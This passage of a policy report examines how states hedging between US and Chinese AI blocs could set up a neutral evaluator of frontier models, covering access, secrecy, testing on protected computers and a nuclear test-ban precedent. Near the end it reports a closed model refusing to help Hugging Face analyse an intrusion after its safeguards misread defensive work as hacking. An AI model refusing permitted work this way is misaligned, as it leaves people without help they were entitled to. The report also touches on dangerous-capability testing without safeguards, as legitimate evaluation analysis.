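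At the June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the coalition, said that "current events" had made the work of the US-UAE partnership "even more meaningful", according to The National (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Washington has relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the UAE after the country's support in the conflict with Iran. Military and political support therefore seems to have mattered more than the UAE's record in AI. A country that could not offer similar support could not expect the same result from copying the UAE's technology policy.

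G42 gave up Huawei equipment but still uses Chinese models. In September 2025 it and MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university, released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The UAE also trains its own Falcon models, and Abu Dhabi's digital government services use OpenAI's models through Microsoft. American officials have so far objected much more to Chinese hardware than to Chinese model weights. That could change, because Martina reports that Pax Silica ultimately aims to reduce its members' reliance on adversaries for AI models as well as for chips and minerals.

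The UAE's engineers can build a competitive model, so they can certainly test one, but the government appears to have no public programme for comparing American and Chinese frontier models. The country's developers publish benchmark scores for their own products, which a foreign ministry could not treat as an independent assessment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so a state institute that ranked Claude above Kimi would face the same doubts as Singapore's.

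### Capacity, bargaining power and exposure

| Country | Technical capacity | Bargaining power | Exposure to American restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | H200 supercomputers, experience with Llama, no known frontier testing | Critical minerals, uranium, location | High, because its planned data centres need Nvidia chips and may have Chinese customers |
| Malaysia | Many data centres, often foreign-owned, no known frontier testing | Sites for data centres, chip packaging plants | High, because the November rule names it and Huawei's chips carry a legal risk |
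| India | A safety institute, subsidised accelerators, many engineers and languages | A huge market and workforce | Moderate |
| UAE | Trains its own models and has large computing centres | Capital, energy, military cooperation | High, because its main projects run on American chips, though relations are good |

India could probably start a serious testing programme first, because it already has an institute and could use domestic hardware. The UAE has more computing power for its size, but it would have to separate its testers from its investors. Kazakhstan and Malaysia would do better to start with local-language tests and leave advanced hacking tests to others until they have more staff.

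For testing, all four countries are much more exposed to American restrictions than to Chinese ones. They can keep the Chinese model weights they already have, but testers need replacement chips from time to time, and buying the most advanced ones usually requires the US government's consent.

### Whether hedging earns access or distrust

Supporters of hedging can point to Kazakhstan, which within about three weeks in summer 2026 joined the American coalition, became a founding member of the Chinese one and signed large commercial agreements with Chinese companies. The leaked letter did not deter American business, since Kazakhtelecom and Firebird's local company signed an initial agreement for a data centre on October 2. Uzbekistan wants to take a similar approach. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to the Uzbek president, told a forum in August that American companies had cutting-edge chips and models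 while Chinese open models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both", according to Eurasianet.

Most of this access has been planned or agreed but not yet delivered, however. The $10 billion for Ekibastuz is a plan, and the Chinese figure is the stated value of agreements, not money spent. It's also unclear how much hedging contributed to this access. Firebird may just want cheap power and land, and Washington wanted Kazakhstan's minerals before either coalition existed.

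Critics say that a country that works with both the United States and China ends up trusted by neither. The draft letter and the alarm that Martina describes are good evidence of American distrust. There is little sign of the same distrust in Beijing. Three weeks after Kazakhstan signed up to Pax Silica, Tokayev sat beside Xi at the Shanghai conference and spoke second. But China gives up nothing by offering a seat at a conference, and a better test of its trust would be whether it let Kazakhstan install an advanced Chinese model with unpublished weights.

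The UAE's experience suggests that Washington rewards countries that give up Chinese hardware. But even loyal partners cannot be sure of getting American models to test, as Britain and South Korea found in June. Joining WAICO makes little difference to a country's access to Chinese models, because India and the UAE can download Kimi or Qwen without joining. The main practical benefit of membership for a tester would be the help with technology exports that China's Commerce Ministry has promised for cooperation among members. That help would matter more if the best Chinese weights stopped being public.

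WAICO membership therefore offers a government mainly interested in testing a modest and uncertain gain, and risks a dispute with the United States, which licenses chip exports to it. Kazakhstan may still have good reasons to belong, such as trade with its largest neighbours and a vote on technical standards. To protect its testing, it could keep Chinese customers off the chips its testers use and ask Washington for written terms before buying more.

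## Proposals for a neutral evaluator

A government under pressure to choose between the United States and China would benefit from a tester that neither country controls. A neutral evaluator is a tester whose access, methods and findings each country accepts as not serving the other. No such body exists for AI models. In 2026, ministers in Singapore and analysts in Britain and the United States proposed parts of one, but few explained how it would get access to the models.

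### The proposals of 2026

Three members of Singapore's government raised the subject within three weeks. Tan Kiat How, a minister for digital development, made the most modest suggestion on September 24, at a forum on Singapore's ties with China. Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Tan wanted countries to agree on what evaluations measure, how capable a model has to be before it needs extra safeguards, and how to report incidents. He did not want every country to regulate AI in the same way.

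Days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries needed common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). On October 12 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global watchdog. Zaidi's *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (2026) reports that it could audit AI systems and progressively tighten requirements. The watchdog would need access to models to audit them, but to tighten requirements it would also need power over the companies, which only the United States and China could give it.

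The case for Britain rests on its technical expertise. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in July that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how to govern it, and that UK AISI's technical credibility gives Britain a useful role. It also advised Britain not to copy any American restrictions on Chinese models. It did not propose Britain as a neutral evaluator for the United States and China. China would have reason to object to that role, because UK AISI had published its test of Kimi K3 jointly with the American government the day before Chatham House made its argument.

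Other proposals would bar companies from selling or distributing a model until it passed a test. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral technical body set standards covering the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model against them, American or Chinese, open or closed, and certify those that passed. Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would have to check that a foreign open-weight model was certified before hosting it.

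Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes a similar proposal for the American market, with continued testing after release and the power to withdraw a model that later proves unsafe. It suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually do the testing better than an American one, and that China could help build it.

The United Nations is a natural place for such an agency, but setting one up there would be slow. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

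### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the talks did not continue under the next American president, and attributes this mainly to staffing. Diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without the institutions that had expertise in testing models or authority over them.

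Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and said the dialogue now existed. Both governments then confirmed a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

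Testing came up publicly on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on testing. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

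As of early December, the two governments have a channel for reporting incidents, and the United States expects them to compare testing methods. Neither has publicly agreed to let the other, or anyone else, test its models. The channel may also be unreliable. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

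Even willing leaders would have trouble finding the right people to send. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. CAISI knows how to test models but cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency has more power, but its benchmark for dangerous hacking ability is secret. In China, neither CnAISDA nor any ministry is clearly responsible for judging frontier models. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model, but officials in Washington can easily see a request for access as an attempt to obtain American technology.

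*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a way around this called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would test its own models for its own reasons, and the two would compare their approaches without having to trust each other. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a certain danger, the Americans could ask how, and the answers would show whether anyone had thought seriously about it.

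Sheehan's plan is the closest to what Bessent described and the most likely to happen. But it would do little for a hedging state such as Malaysia, which would learn nothing from private talks between American and Chinese testers unless they published their methods. Even then, Malaysia would have no results that both sides accepted.

### Five conditions for neutrality

A neutral evaluator would need comparable access to both sides' models, independence in its funding and alliances, and enough secrecy to protect developers and contain dangerous findings. It would also need methods that both sides accept and somebody willing to act on its results.

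A neutral evaluator would need comparable access to each model, but not identical access. Because Kimi K3 can be examined more closely than Claude, the evaluator could base its main comparison on tests that both sides permit and report any extra findings from open weights separately. Chinese companies would have to make concessions too. For a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, the evaluator would need a version without safeguards, like the one it requested from OpenAI.

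It is easier to make an evaluator independent of its funders than of national alliances. Developers from both countries could pay equal fees in advance into a fund they did not control, much as Huawei paid for Britain's evaluation centre without controlling its findings. But Singapore's state investor owns part of Anthropic, Britain is an American ally, and Kazakhstan's membership of both coalitions has made Washington more suspicious of it. An evaluator with staff from several countries would probably be more convincing than one that relied on a single country's claim to have no interests.

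The two sides could agree on how to test for some dangers. According to Asia Society, China's official AI safety framework of September 2025 covers hacking, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, all of which also worry American testers. Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss than hacking, because neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons, while each suspects the other of cyberattacks. Where people grade the answers, the tester could remove the models' names first, though a grader may still recognise a model's style.

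Agreeing on what a score means would be harder. A neutral tester could report that a model completed 20 of 41 attacks, but not whether this crossed the American threshold for a "covered frontier model", because that threshold is classified.

A neutral evaluator also needs someone to act on its results. MacCarthy's certificate would give developers a strong reason to cooperate if both governments recognised it. China already requires AI services to pass its own review before they reach the public, and MacCarthy notes that it has approved no American model. A good safety result would not change that, because the Chinese review covers political content. He also plans to enforce certificates through hosting sites such as Hugging Face, but once a company has published a model's weights, people can share copies without those sites.

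Hedging states could themselves act on the results when they buy models. If the governments of Southeast Asia agreed to buy only models that had been through a published test, developers that refused the test would lose sales. One small country making the same demand would have much less effect.

### Why secrecy is the hardest condition

An evaluator that tests both American and Chinese models learns things that each side wants to keep from the other. Suppose an institute in Jakarta tests an unreleased American model and discovers that dividing a task in a certain way doubles the model's success at writing attack code. The institute then tests a closed Chinese model. If it uses the same technique, the Chinese developer may see the technique in the prompts and learn from it. If it doesn't, it will underestimate the Chinese model and the comparison will be unfair.

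Sheehan acknowledges that working out how to test for an ability can be hard to separate from working out how to build it. He would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. That rule is sensible for safeguards but less useful for dangerous capability tests, where the tester tries to draw out as much of the model's ability as possible.

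Findings are also hard to keep from governments. If a model discovers a flaw in widely used software, the institute should tell the software's maker. But Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days, and Anthropic has promised to notify the American government of significant jailbreaks. A finding sent to a company may therefore soon reach its government, which could exploit the flaw before anyone has repaired it.

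Export law might forbid some of this work. In June the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export, so an institute abroad might need a licence to test an American model without its safeguards. The licence could bar the institute from passing technical details to Chinese citizens, including those on its own staff. China's draft controls also cover hacking technology, so an institute could need permission from both governments to publish a comparison of the models' hacking skills.

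Test records are also sensitive because they could be used to distil a model. On September 8 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, according to Lim and Kok. China called the accusation groundless. Distillation requires large amounts of a model's output, which long agent tests produce. If a tester gave a model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking puzzles, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the logs could reach a billion tokens, and American officials would want to know who could read them.

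The institute could put separate teams on American and Chinese models, as law firms do when two clients have opposing interests. That would reduce leaks, but the teams would find it harder to check that they had tried equally hard.

### Testing on protected computers

Some of these secrets can be kept from the tester. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation whose software lets people study data and models without receiving a copy. Both are American, so the agreement does not show that rival governments would trust the method. But the same approach could let a developer and a tester work together while hiding their material from each other.

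The developer and the tester would first inspect the program that administers the questions and calculates the score, and each would record its checksum. The program would then start inside a trusted execution environment, whose hardware would sign a statement identifying the program. After checking the signature, the developer would send the key for its encrypted weights and the tester the key for its encrypted questions. The program would run the test, release only the agreed results, and erase everything else.

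Scores alone reveal very little about the weights. If a test has n tasks that a model can pass or fail, the total can take n + 1 values, so it carries at most

log₂(n + 1)

bits of information. For 41 tasks this is about 5.4 bits. Reporting each task separately would reveal up to 41 bits. Kimi K3's weights take up about 11 trillion bits in compressed form, so nobody could reconstruct a model of that size from its scores.

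However, hiding the logs makes mistakes harder to find. By reading the logs, Japan's institute discovered what had spoiled its first test of GLM-5.3. A tester who received only that first score might have declared the model nearly harmless. The program could also release a few warning signs, such as how often the model used each tool, but these would catch only faults that someone had anticipated.

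| Material | Why someone wants it secret | Can a protected computer hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival could run the model | Yes |
| Test questions | A developer could train on them | Yes |
| Full logs | A rival could train on them | Yes, but faults become harder to find |
| Ways of bringing out a dangerous ability | A rival could use them to improve its own models | From the developer, but not from the tester who wrote them |
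| The finding that a model is dangerous | Attackers would know which model to use | No, if anyone is to act on it |

The computer could stay in the developer's country so that the weights would not cross a border. This would fit China's draft rules, but the US government could again treat the tester's use of the model as an export. A Chinese developer would also have to trust the signature of a chip manufacturer that is probably American.

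### The scientists who prepared the nuclear test ban

Scientists from rival countries have already built a shared system for measuring underground nuclear explosions, which shake the ground much as earthquakes do. They did so without waiting for their governments to agree on a treaty.

The first attempt was in 1958, when experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. They finished in less than two months. New American underground tests soon suggested that small explosions were harder to recognise than the experts had assumed. Soviet officials saw the new data as an attempt to reopen a settled question, and governments never built the network.

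In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts with members from both blocs and from neutral countries. The conference asked the group to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data, but did not let it judge the most political question, whether the exchange would be good enough to verify a nuclear test ban.

The group's first report, in 1978, proposed about 50 stations and divided their data into two levels. Stations would routinely send short measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength, and would send full recordings only when another country asked for them. AI testers could copy this division by always exchanging scores and settings but opening full logs only when two results disagreed.

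The group then tested its design. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged the short measurements for two months. A second trial, in 1991, used full recordings and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. A third began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose monitoring system is based on this work. Because the trials came before the signing, the scientists could find faults without anyone accusing a government of cheating.

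The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and a data centre in Vienna sends their data to all members. The treaty leaves it to the member states, not the centre, to judge whether a country has tested a bomb, so they can share the measurements even when they disagree about what to do. The UN's scientific panel on AI chose a similar role in 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

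The United States and China have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. Most of its monitoring network operates anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. A measuring system can therefore be useful even when the agreement it was meant for has not taken effect.

The comparison has limits. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Sweden could record a Soviet explosion without Moscow's permission. Anyone can likewise examine an open-weight model, but outsiders can't measure a closed model unless its developer agrees. The scientists also had 20 years to agree on methods, and underground explosions produced the same kinds of waves in 1996 as in 1976. AI testers would have to agree on methods while the models changed every few months.

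### Three objections

Most hedging states lack the skill to serve as a neutral evaluator. Even Singapore's institute has never published a test of whether a model could help make a weapon. Lack of skill matters more in a neutral evaluator than in an ordinary tester, because governments might rely on the evaluator's finding of no danger when a more skilled team would have found one.

The nuclear precedent offers a partial answer. A Swede, Ola Dahlman, chaired the expert group for most of its existence, and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its scientific secretary. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but both had spent years developing excellent earthquake stations, and Norway had American help with its main one. A hedging state could likewise become very good at one kind of test before offering to judge whole models. It would need to show that it could reproduce other institutes' published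 results, and should expect this to take years.

A neutral evaluator is largely unnecessary for models with open weights, since anyone who doubts CAISI's results for Kimi, for example, can download the model and repeat the tests. Just Security cites the American assessment of Kimi K3 as proof that testers can examine Chinese open models without special arrangements. A country gains more from several laboratories publishing comparable results than from one official verdict.

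Relying on doubters to repeat a test doesn't work for closed models, which include the strongest American ones and a growing number of Chinese ones. Someone who doubts a result from testing Claude Fable 5.2 with its safeguards removed cannot repeat that test. Repeating a test also takes machines and staff that many governments don't have, so those governments would still need to decide whose results to believe.

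The hardest objection to answer is that neither power would accept an unfavourable verdict. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve America's lead. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing says it takes safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it catching up, according to Lim and Kok. It is hard to imagine the Commerce Department changing its policy if an institute in Kuala Lumpur found a Chinese model safer than an American one.

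Defenders of a neutral evaluator can reply that other countries could also use its results. A health ministry in Jakarta, for example, could use them whether or not Washington liked them. But the American and Chinese governments can still withhold access, most likely if they expect an embarrassing verdict. This objection probably rules out a full referee for closed models for now. It is much weaker against roles that involve no verdict and no secret material.

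### Smaller roles

A state could host joint tests without judging anything. American and Chinese teams would bring their own software, run the same tests on the same open-weight models and watch each other work. The host would provide isolated machines and visas. It would also have to check who could legally attend, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main testing bodies, has been on the American Entity List since 2025. Asia Society thinks this would make the academy's participation awkward.

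Checking methods requires more skill but no more access. An institute could take one published test from CAISI and one from a Chinese laboratory, run both on Kimi and Amazon Ergo, and report whether it could reproduce the scores. It could also check whether the settings favoured one country's models. Its report would assess the tests without ranking the models, so both governments would have less reason to object. If it found the same kind of fault in an American test and a Chinese one, publishing both findings would do more for its reputation than declaring itself neutral.

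The least demanding role is to publish existing results side by side, with their settings and any disagreements. This could include facts that a single ranking leaves out. During the July attack on Hugging Face, the company asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion. According to Just Security, the model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then successfully used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A table of hacking scores would put the best American models first, but a buyer defending a network would also want to know about the refusal.

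| Role | Access it needs | Secrets it learns | How it could lose trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of joint tests | Open weights | Few, if each team keeps its own records | It gives one team better conditions or spies on the guests |
| Checker of methods | Open weights and published tests | None, unless it accepts private tests | It looks for faults in only one side's tests |
| Publisher of side-by-side results | Public reports | None | It leaves out results that favour one side |
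| Full referee | Closed models without safeguards, from both sides | Many | Either government dislikes a verdict or suspects a leak |

A state could begin with the publisher's role, which a few people could manage, and add the others as its staff gained experience. Publishing carries a risk because somebody has to choose which results to include. Even a complete collection would contain mostly American findings about Chinese models, because CAISI has published far more tests of named Chinese models than any Chinese body has published of American ones. The publisher could partly correct this imbalance by running the same tests on American open-weight models and labelling those results as its own.
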